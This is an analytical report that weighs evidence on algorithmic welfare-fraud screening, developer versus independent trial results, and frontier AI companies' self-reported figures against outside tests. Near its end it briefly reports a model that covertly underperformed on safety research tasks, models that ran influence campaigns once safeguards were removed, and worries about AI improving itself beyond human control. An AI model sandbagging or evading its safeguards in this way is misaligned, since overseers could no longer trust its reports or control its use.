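Michigan could have found errors this common without a trial by having an official check a random sample of the automated findings before it sent out the letters. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample of 50 will usually show an error rate between 75% and 95%.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to replace staff in the first screening of welfare applications, which picks out those that need investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It said in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

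Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on unusual access. The city gave the newsroom the model and the code, ran the newsroom's tests on confidential records and returned the totals.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city first tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch citizens and 33.3% of non-citizens. When problems are more common in one group's applications, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless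 investigation harms the person investigated.

To do this, it gave past cases different weights and retrained the model. Justified investigations of people with non-Western nationalities counted for less than before, and unjustified ones counted for more. The weights for people with Western nationalities changed in the opposite direction. On the old applications, most of the gap disappeared.

The city then used the model on all new applications for about three months in 2023. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem was about the same as when staff did the screening. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

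This was a before-and-after comparison, since the model had fully replaced the staff's screening. It would have been better to randomly assign half of the new applications to the model and half to staff. Part of the poor result also came from the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags half of the applications with a problem and a third of the others. Its flags will be correct 60% of the time if half of all applications have a problem, but only 10% of the time if 7% do.

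Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have reduced the number of investigations but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may be chance, as the published account gives no margins of error. The pilot therefore doesn't prove that a better-tuned model would have failed, but the city had no evidence of a benefit to weigh against the harm of extra investigations. Political pressure also contributed to the decision, according to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The project had cost hundreds of thousands of euros, far less than MiDAS.

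### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to support people until their first benefit payment. A caseworker reviews the requests the model rates as high-risk and decides whether to pay.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is around three times better at identifying risk than a random control group. The comparison is fairly good because DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which. But it measures how often flags are correct, not the effect on fraud, and most flags can still be wrong if few requests are bad to begin with. DWP put fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If the same share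 of requests are bad, about 22% of the flagged ones would be, and more than three-quarters of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Being wrongly flagged harms them far less than a false debt would, though. Approved requests were delayed by a median of one day, and claimants had the trouble of finding extra evidence.

DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in the three years to March 2025. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) repeats this as the department's estimate and adds that DWP doesn't know what the model cost to develop and run. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that DWP told MPs the savings came from about 7,000 rejected requests. That is about £630 each, close to the average advance of £570, so the estimate looks like the face value of the rejected loans. If so,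 it assumes that every rejection was right, that no other check would have stopped the payment and that nobody reapplied successfully. DWP treats a caseworker's rejection as confirmation of fraud, and rejected applicants can apply again.

The department also credits the model with helping to cut advances fraud by more than half. Auditors had suspected £98 million to £147 million of fraudulent claims in the first 18 months of online applications, or roughly £65 million to £100 million a year. The estimate had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million by 2021–22, just before the model came into regular use, and was between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. These last two ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all since the model arrived. If it did fall, the model probably contributed little, since it saves £1.5 million a year and DWP itself says that its other controls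 prevented much more. All of these figures predate the effectiveness assessment that DWP sent to MPs in July 2026 (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

Independent scrutiny of bias has been limited too. DWP's own analysis found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although caseworkers were no more likely to reject their requests. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP had enough data to test. In August 2026, the body that monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain reported that DWP had shown it evidence that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, but it couldn't publish the evidence because it was classified (IMA, 2026). Even without using nationality, a model can flag non-UK nationals more often if it uses characteristics that are more common among them.

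### Reviews that claim much larger savings

DWP attributes far larger savings to Targeted Case Reviews, in which agents check existing Universal Credit claims. Simple data rules select most of the claims. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £581 million up to March 2025, against spending of £358 million. It also reports a savings target of £13.6 billion by March 2030.

The estimate adds the past overpayments DWP expects to recover to the future ones it thinks it prevented. Suppose an agent finds that a claimant has received £100 a month too much for ten months. If DWP expects to recover half of the £1,000 and assumes the error would have lasted another year, it counts £500 + £1,200 = £1,700. If the claimant would have reported the change in their circumstances two months later anyway, the saving was £700. In 2023–24 DWP changed its assumptions about recovery and how long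 errors last, so each overpayment found from 2024–25 onwards counts as a larger saving. Its reported savings from all counter-fraud work rose from £1.35 billion to £2 billion in 2024–25, partly because of the new assumptions.

The rules' hit rate is disappointing. Agents found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25, while 24% of the claims in DWP's annual random sample had errors. At face value, DWP would have done better by choosing claims at random. The department reasonably objects that the random sample counts any error above 10p, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. In its own analysis from October 2024, it estimated that targeting uncovered about 12 percentage points more error. Some of the reviewed claims are chosen at random, so DWP could settle the matter by publishing the hit rate and average error for those claims and for the targeted ones.

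The reviews are also expensive. A contractor handled nearly 155,000 of them for about £42 million, or £270 each. At that price, checking the 6,500 people in the opening example would cost £1.76 million, which is more than the guilty people among them owe.

The random sample is the best evidence of progress because it measures an outcome rather than an output such as alerts or arrests. DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7% the year before and the lowest rate since the benefit's full roll-out, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The sample can't show which of DWP's many measures is responsible for the fall. The auditor still qualified the department's accounts over fraud and error, for the 38th year in a row.

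In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what share DWP had upheld. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no figures for referrals and cited its commitment to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31. Its statement about referrals may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to a caseworker, not a fraud investigator.

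DWP is testing a model to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP could randomly assign claims to selection by the model or by the existing rules, without telling agents which method selected each claim, and compare the money corrected per hour of work. It could also wait a year before reviewing a random group of flagged claims. This would show how long errors last, which the savings formula currently assumes.

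### Predictions that caseworkers didn't open

Employment agencies use similar predictions to decide what help a jobseeker should get. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, reports a randomised trial of such a tool in Switzerland. For each jobseeker, the software predicted how many months of stable employment would follow each available programme, such as a training course or a subsidised job. It then sorted the programmes into the significantly best, the intermediate and the worst.

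The trial ran in 21 employment offices from May to December 2005, with the software randomly assigned to half of the caseworkers in each office. These caseworkers had an hour of training and were encouraged to choose from the best group of programmes, but could still decide for themselves. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* reports that, of 35,390 jobseekers, 29% were first assigned to one of the best programmes and 12% to the top recommendation, whether or not their caseworker had the software.

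This null result is fairly precise, so a large effect on caseworkers' choices is unlikely. The margin of error on the 29% comparison would be about one percentage point if the choices for different jobseekers were independent. The true margin is wider because each caseworker chose for many people.

Caseworkers never looked at the prediction for nearly two-thirds of jobseekers. The researchers think that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that an outside tool would eventually limit their freedom to decide. How they received the predictions may also have mattered. These caseworkers had to download a separate report for each person, whereas GeoMatch's placement officers and Colorado's child protection teams, who did use their tools, saw the results while making each decision.

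J-PAL suggests rewarding caseworkers who follow the recommendations. That would be premature, because the trial could not establish whether the recommendations were any good. If caseworkers choose the same programmes with the software as without it, the quality of its advice can't be judged from jobseekers' later employment. An agency could test the advice by randomly assigning some jobseekers to the programme the software recommends, letting caseworkers choose for the rest, and comparing how many months each group spends in work.

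## Whether independent evaluators find smaller effects

Developers helped run several of the strongest trials of algorithmic tools, including the crime-map trial in Los Angeles and the refugee-placement trial in Switzerland. There are too few such trials to directly compare developers' results with independent ones. Researchers in criminal justice, education and medicine have many more studies to compare, and often find larger effects when the developer is involved. They disagree about why.

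### The size of the gap

A 2005 meta-analysis pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individual offenders from reoffending. Effects were large when the programme's developers tested it and about zero when independent evaluators did. Of 50 earlier meta-analyses, 12 had looked for such a gap, and 11 of those had found larger effects when evaluators were involved in the programme. All 300 trials were randomised, so weak designs can't explain the gap in their results. But developers and independent evaluators mostly tested different programmes, and the developers' programmes may have been better.

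In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared developers' and independent studies of the same education programmes, drawn from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of research that meets set standards. Studies that the developer ran or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. If an independent study found a gain of 0.10 standard deviations in test scores, a developer's study would typically find 0.17.

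A 2019 draft of this work included 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and maths programmes, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, and the draft's estimate that effects were about 80% higher in developer studies than in independent ones is an average over those 18.

### Bias or better delivery

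In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner set out two explanations for why developers find larger effects than independent evaluators do. The "cynical view" is that developers make choices that favour their programme, such as dropping participants who would weaken the results or leaving a failed trial unpublished. The "high fidelity view" is that the programme really does work better when its developer is there to train staff and make sure they follow it.

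If bias causes the gap, the gap should shrink when researchers register their plans, use outcomes the developer didn't choose and publish every result. If differences in delivery cause it, those precautions should make little difference, but the gap should shrink when independent evaluators test a programme that staff deliver as well as the developer's own team would.

Eisner listed four programmes that had done well in their developers' studies and badly in independent ones. One of them, Reconnecting Youth, brought together teenagers at high risk of drug use. Independent evaluators found that it did harm, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor delivery explained the worse results. The developers' favourable study was not randomised, and many of the teenagers offered the programme had refused to take part.

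Project ALERT, a school programme against drug use, is a better example of how delivery could explain the difference in results. Teachers ran it in the developers' trials, while the independent trial used adults and teenagers hired through a state extension service and found no effect. A later analysis of the independent trial found benefits where the group leaders were more conscientious and sociable. That is plausible, but the evaluators looked for this pattern after finding no effect, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

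Evidence of bias is more direct in education. Wolf and her team found signs that developers withhold disappointing results. One developer excluded some pupils from the programme group after they had been randomly assigned to it, according to The Hechinger Report. Developers also tend to write their own tests. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, analysed 645 studies and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Such a test may favour the programme without being rigged, simply because it covers what the programme teaches, but a school that wants better readers needs to know whether pupils also improve on an ordinary reading test.

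Developers may find larger effects because they deliver a programme better or because they influence the result, and much of the evidence fits both explanations. In psychotherapy trials, researchers tend to find larger effects for treatments they favour. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions* cites a large study in which this tendency was stronger when the treatment's developer had also trained or supervised the therapists. Those therapists may have been better at the treatment, or the developer may have had more chances to influence the result. A review of anti-bullying programmes, *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, also found significantly larger reductions when developers took part in the evaluation, and offers both explanations.

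### How unpublished failures create a gap

Selective publication can produce a ratio of 1.7 even if every trial is run honestly and the programme works equally well in all of them. Suppose a programme truly raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, and each trial compares 65 pupils who get it with 65 who don't. The standard error of each trial's estimate is about √(2/65), or 0.175, so some estimates will be near zero and others near double the true effect.

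Independent evaluators publish all their trials, which average 0.20. The developer publishes only the more favourable half. The top half of a normal distribution averages about 0.8 standard errors above the middle, so the developer's published trials average

0.20 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.34

which is 1.7 times the true effect. With 650 pupils in each group, the same habit would give an average of about 0.24, or 1.2 times the truth. If the programme did nothing at all, the small published trials would still average 0.14.

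This means that the gap in education is not, by itself, evidence of better delivery. It doesn't prove that selective publication caused the gap, because real developers' studies vary in size and nobody knows what share of them goes unpublished.

Governments usually publish the trials they commission, whatever the results. *A framework for learning from null results* makes this point about American education trials, but argues that the What Works Clearinghouse is probably missing many studies of programmes that failed. Across 141 large trials commissioned by public bodies in Britain and the United States, covering more than 1.2 million pupils, the average effect was only 0.06 standard deviations. Some of the difference from smaller studies must come from the programmes themselves, since large trials often test them in ordinary schools with less support.

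### When independent evaluators find more

Independent evaluators can have their own reasons to want a particular result. In *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, a reply to Eisner, Sherman and Strang (2009) argue that some may want the attention that comes from debunking a popular programme, while others may want to please a government agency that could fund them again. Their example is a 1970s police patrol experiment in Kansas City, which covered only 15 patrol beats and found substantial but statistically non-significant differences in robbery. The evaluators concluded that patrols had no effect, which misled the field for almost two decades. Sherman helped to lead the larger trial that contradicted this conclusion, so he is not a neutral judge, but the objection is sound for a trial that small.

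Sherman and Strang also offer a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. They designed or directed 12 randomised trials. In the four they analysed themselves, in Canberra, the average effect on reconvictions was zero. In the eight that others analysed, offenders assigned to the meetings had 0.19 standard deviations fewer reconvictions (0.09 to 0.29).

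This shows that developers don't always report better results, but it is weak evidence that they tend to report worse ones. The difference between the two sets of trials has a p-value of about 0.05, based on the published intervals. The police in Canberra also ran the scheme less consistently, and the two sets mostly differed in whether the meetings replaced prosecution or were added to it.

The example is more useful for showing how hard it is to say who is independent. In Canberra, Sherman and Strang told police that they were the independent evaluators, and only later decided that they probably counted as developers. In Britain they ran the scheme while a separate team analysed seven of the trials. That team's statistically significant result, 27% fewer reconvictions, came from an analysis that Sherman had suggested after reading the team's draft. Almost none of this appeared in the published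 reports, so a meta-analyst could easily have misclassified the trials as "developer" or "independent".

Policing provides another counterexample. A later meta-analysis of 42 evaluations of hot spots policing and similar strategies recorded how much the evaluators had helped to design the strategy or fix problems in carrying it out. Greater involvement was not associated with larger effects. One of the analysts had led evaluations of this kind, so he too had an interest in the answer. The evaluators were also mostly advising police forces, which gave them less reason to exaggerate than a company selling software. With only 42 studies, the analysis could also have missed a moderate difference.

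### Weaker designs, better results

A study's design may matter more than who runs it. In 2001 David Weisburd, Cynthia Lum and Anthony Petrosino found that in criminal justice research, weaker designs tended to give more favourable results. Cheung and Slavin found the same tendency in education studies, where effects were significantly larger in quasi-experiments than in randomised trials.

Differences in study design alone can lead developers and independent evaluators to report different effects. This might explain any difference between the effects reported in PredPol's press releases and in RAND's Shreveport trial.

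The size of a study matters as well as whether it is randomised. In 185 studies of maths programmes, Slavin and Smith (2009) found that effect sizes differed much more between small and large studies than between randomised studies and those that matched similar pupils. Selective publication would produce that pattern, because chance affects the results of small studies more.

The link between weak designs and large effects also has exceptions. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion* (Valdebenito, Gaffney and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 evaluations of programmes meant to keep pupils from being suspended or expelled. Randomised trials did not find smaller effects than quasi-experiments, but independent evaluators found the smallest effects, at 0.055 standard deviations compared with 0.104 overall.

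### Newer evidence from health and AI

Recent studies in health are less consistent than the older work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among the 600 most-cited clinical trials published in those years, those with industry involvement were more likely to favour the sponsor, and the non-randomised ones almost always did. But *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a 2023 study of heart trials, found no link between industry funding and effect size, though only 12% of those trials had no industry funding, which left few to compare.

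In *Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?*, Leijten, Melendez‐Torres and colleagues (2025) analysed 244 randomised trials with nearly 29,000 families. Trials with a developer among the authors did not find reliably larger effects, so the gap may not appear in every field. Trials with a registered plan found smaller effects, as the bias explanation predicts, but they also tend to be newer and may differ in other ways.

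The closest comparison to algorithmic tools may be software that treats insomnia. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, compared 28 results from trials of apps and online therapy. The correlation between company involvement and effect size was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. With so few results, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.53, so the study could easily have missed a real link. Only three of the 28 results had an author affiliated with a company. Trials with company ties were of lower quality on average, which is a reason for caution even without a clear difference in effect size.

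Better delivery of an AI tool can also mean that a more skilled person operates it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a 2026 review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, argues that when developers prepare the specimens, run the system and interpret its output, they measure how well it works when experts use it. It says that errors the developers know how to avoid return when ordinary clinicians take over. The review bases this on how the studies were set up and doesn't measure how many errors return.

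For general-purpose AI models, developers' scores can seldom be compared with independent ones. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different prompts and settings can change a result, so these differences do not necessarily mean that developers inflate their scores.

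### Discounting a developer's result

Readers can reasonably expect a developer's result to be somewhat too high, especially if the trial was small and nobody registered a plan, but it isn't reasonable to divide the result by 1.7. That ratio is an average for American reading and maths programmes, and the invented example shows that the same publishing habit can inflate a result by 20% or 70%, or produce an apparent effect where there is none. Halving an effect because the developer wrote the test and then also dividing it by 1.7 could correct for the same bias twice, since developer-written tests may be part of the reason for the 1.7 ratio.

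The details of a trial are a better guide to how far to trust a developer's estimate than a fixed ratio is. The design of the Swiss refugee trial left its developers few opportunities for bias, so cutting their estimate from 2.2 points to 1.3 would be arbitrary. Applying a ratio would not correct the problem in Los Angeles, which was the developers' choice of which number to emphasise.

An agency deciding whether to buy a tool should also expect a smaller effect if the developer's result, though accurate, depended on better training and support than the agency will have. In the 2018 version of the school exclusion review, *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, 16 trials under carefully controlled conditions found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, while 18 evaluations of established programmes in more ordinary conditions found 0.13.

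Trial reports are starting to give readers more of the information they need. Under the current international guideline, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, authors should state the funder's role in designing, running, analysing and reporting a trial. This doesn't reveal unreported trials, so before signing a contract, an agency could ask the developer for a list of every evaluation it has started, with the results of those it never published.

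## What frontier AI companies report after release and what outside tests found

Frontier AI companies publish figures on how much time released models save, how much work they do, how effective their safeguards are and how they misbehave. The companies usually choose what to measure, and outsiders can rarely repeat the measurements. But researchers have tested a few of these products in randomised trials, and others have checked chatbots' answers against the facts.

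### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April ahead of the US midterms, reports tests of its Claude models on 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated influence campaigns, where the user tries to manipulate public opinion over several messages, the models scored 94% and 90%, respectively.

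Even with no failures in 300 harmful requests, the true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 1%, and someone determined to misuse a model can keep rephrasing. Anthropic gives no scores for earlier models or competitors' models. It published the method and data for a separate test of political bias, so outsiders can repeat that test, but it offers no dataset for the 600 election requests.

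Anthropic also asked the models more than 600 questions about the midterms. One model searched the web for 92% of them and the other for 95%. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But these figures don't measure whether users got correct information, since a model can search and still find last year's deadline or misread this year's.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Only Google can check these usage figures, and they don't show how much longer its engineers would have taken without AI.

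Anthropic surveyed its own staff to measure how useful its models are for research, and cited the answers in its February 2026 risk report. The company argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, so a low figure, unusually, helped its case.

Companies sometimes report misbehaviour that outsiders would have been unlikely to discover. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

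### Programmers who felt faster

People can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. They randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

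The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The sample was small, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The programmers also averaged five years' experience on their projects, and AI may help people more when they are new to the code.

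The 19% figure is also out of date. It comes from tools available between February and June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more).

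Neither estimate is statistically significant on its own. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce, with a p-value of about 0.02 if the two estimates are treated as independent. However, it compares all 16 original programmers with the ten who were willing to come back.

METR thinks the new figures probably understate the benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose nine of a programmer's ten tasks take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without it and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the programmer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

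Other programmers declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

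Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so neither trial measures their effect on programmers in late 2026. The gap of 39 percentage points between the time the programmers thought they saved and the measured result is still a good reason to distrust surveys of time saved.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known British figure for time saved in office work comes from that kind of survey. According to the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, twelve public bodies gave 20,000 employees an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office software, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Microsoft publicised the result on its website as a "significant productivity boost" if extended across the public workforce.

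Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, so the true saving could be zero if office workers misjudge AI's effect a fifth as badly as the programmers did. They may well judge it better, since drafting an email is a shorter and more familiar job than fixing a bug, but a survey can't show that.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, evaluated its own use of 1,000 Copilot licences from October 2024 to March 2025. Most users again saved time, mainly on written work, but some other tasks took longer. The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

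These results are compatible, because someone who drafts a report 26 minutes faster may use the time to do more work, check the draft or write a longer one. The evaluation is also poor evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the department itself says the evaluation had no counterfactual.

About 70% of the department's users were volunteers, who probably expected more from the tool than their colleagues did. The department picked the other 30% at random to make the findings more representative. Agencies usually resist this part of a randomised trial. Having done it, the department missed an opportunity to also track 300 people who had not been picked and compare how much work the two groups completed.

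The Department for Work and Pensions took part in the same experiment and produced a third figure. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, who all work for the department, estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. That is about a quarter lower than the 26 minutes, but it doesn't contradict that figure because it covers only those eight tasks. The paper also reported better "perceived work quality", which is a weaker claim than saying the work itself improved.

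### A clinic tool in Kenya

OpenAI has a better-supported claim from medicine. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's models to build AI Consult, which reads what clinicians enter into a patient's record and warns them of possible mistakes. OpenAI reported that in a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

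The study had a comparison group, and physicians rated the errors, so it is much stronger evidence than a survey. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), the paper behind the claim, also estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But many patients recover after a treatment error, and others stay ill despite correct treatment, so the number of errors prevented doesn't show how many patients benefited.

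In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. About half had a nearly identical version of the tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%).

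After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. In Kawangware, for instance, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Adjusting for this is sensible, but the apparent benefit therefore depends on the statistical model.

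The trial found no significant benefit, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. If 15% fewer errors meant 15% fewer failures, the tool would help about 3 patients in every 1,000. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take about 32,000 patients in each group, before adjusting for patients who share clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues reasonably conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

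The tool was a clear success judged by clinicians' notes, but not by two other measures. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool. Results were similar for treatment plans. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever.

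Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. The experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The tool might help patients more if clinicians followed its advice more often, but that would need a separate test.

The running cost was about 4 US cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

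Three of the trial's authors work at Penda, including Robert Korom, the first author of the earlier study, and none works at OpenAI. The team registered the trial and published a main result that was disappointing for Penda. GPT-4o is much weaker than OpenAI's current models, so a newer version of the tool may well perform better. Chicago's police made the same argument about a newer version of their list of high-risk people, but they never tested that version.

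### Chatbots and the midterms

Companies also described how they would help voters before the November 2026 elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated on 20 October, says that ChatGPT now draws on Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with election officials. The document doesn't report how often ChatGPT's answers are correct.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. About 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT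 in one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

Claude got one answer in three wrong, which is surprisingly high given how often Anthropic found its models searching the web. The models or settings may have differed from those in Anthropic's own test. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the nonprofit's test used Anthropic's developer interface. The objection is fair because most voters would use the ordinary website, where Claude also displays a banner linking to official voting information. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

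Dewey Digital, the firm that ran the test, presented its findings partly as help with preparing "AI strategies", so it may gain from the attention. But two other tests also found many errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that 29% of chatbots' answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. The rest, 12% of all answers, could have seriously misled someone, and this is the better figure to compare with the nonprofit's.

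The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri and that Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Writing a complete guide is much harder than answering a question about a deadline, so these results can't be compared directly with the other two.

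Schaul and Duncan also write that the companies' partnerships with providers of election information did not prevent significant errors. That is true, but the partnerships may have prevented many others. ChatGPT's new source covers registration, deadlines and polling places, so an invented Senate race is weak evidence about whether the source works. OpenAI could measure the effect by asking the same questions with and without the source.

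These tests can show that an answer is wrong without a comparison group, because a registration deadline is a matter of fact, but they would need one to show that chatbots leave voters worse informed. Voters who didn't ask Claude might have used an ordinary search engine, asked a relative or not looked at all, and the published results don't show how often those voters get the date wrong.

### When the company reports bad news

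Anthropic's April announcement includes some unfavourable results from a test of whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task, but without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. Findings like this, or OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra, are easier to believe than favourable ones because the company had less reason to exaggerate them, but readers can't tell from them how many other problems a company has found and not disclosed.

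It isn't always clear which result a company would prefer. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. That result doesn't help sell AI to programmers, but it is reassuring to anyone who worries that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can control it. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

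Both statements could be true. Decrypt reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, but that is only a before-and-after comparison. If each advance is harder than the last, AI may be the reason progress hasn't slowed. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't provide a better comparison. He also credited AI with the lab's faster launch schedule, but a company can launch models more often by changing less each time.

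### Outside reviews of company risk reports

A few outsiders have seen evidence that companies don't publish. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on the staff survey, with access to some non-public material. It judged the evidence inadequate because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument focused on full automation of research, although a model could create similar dangers by greatly speeding up research.

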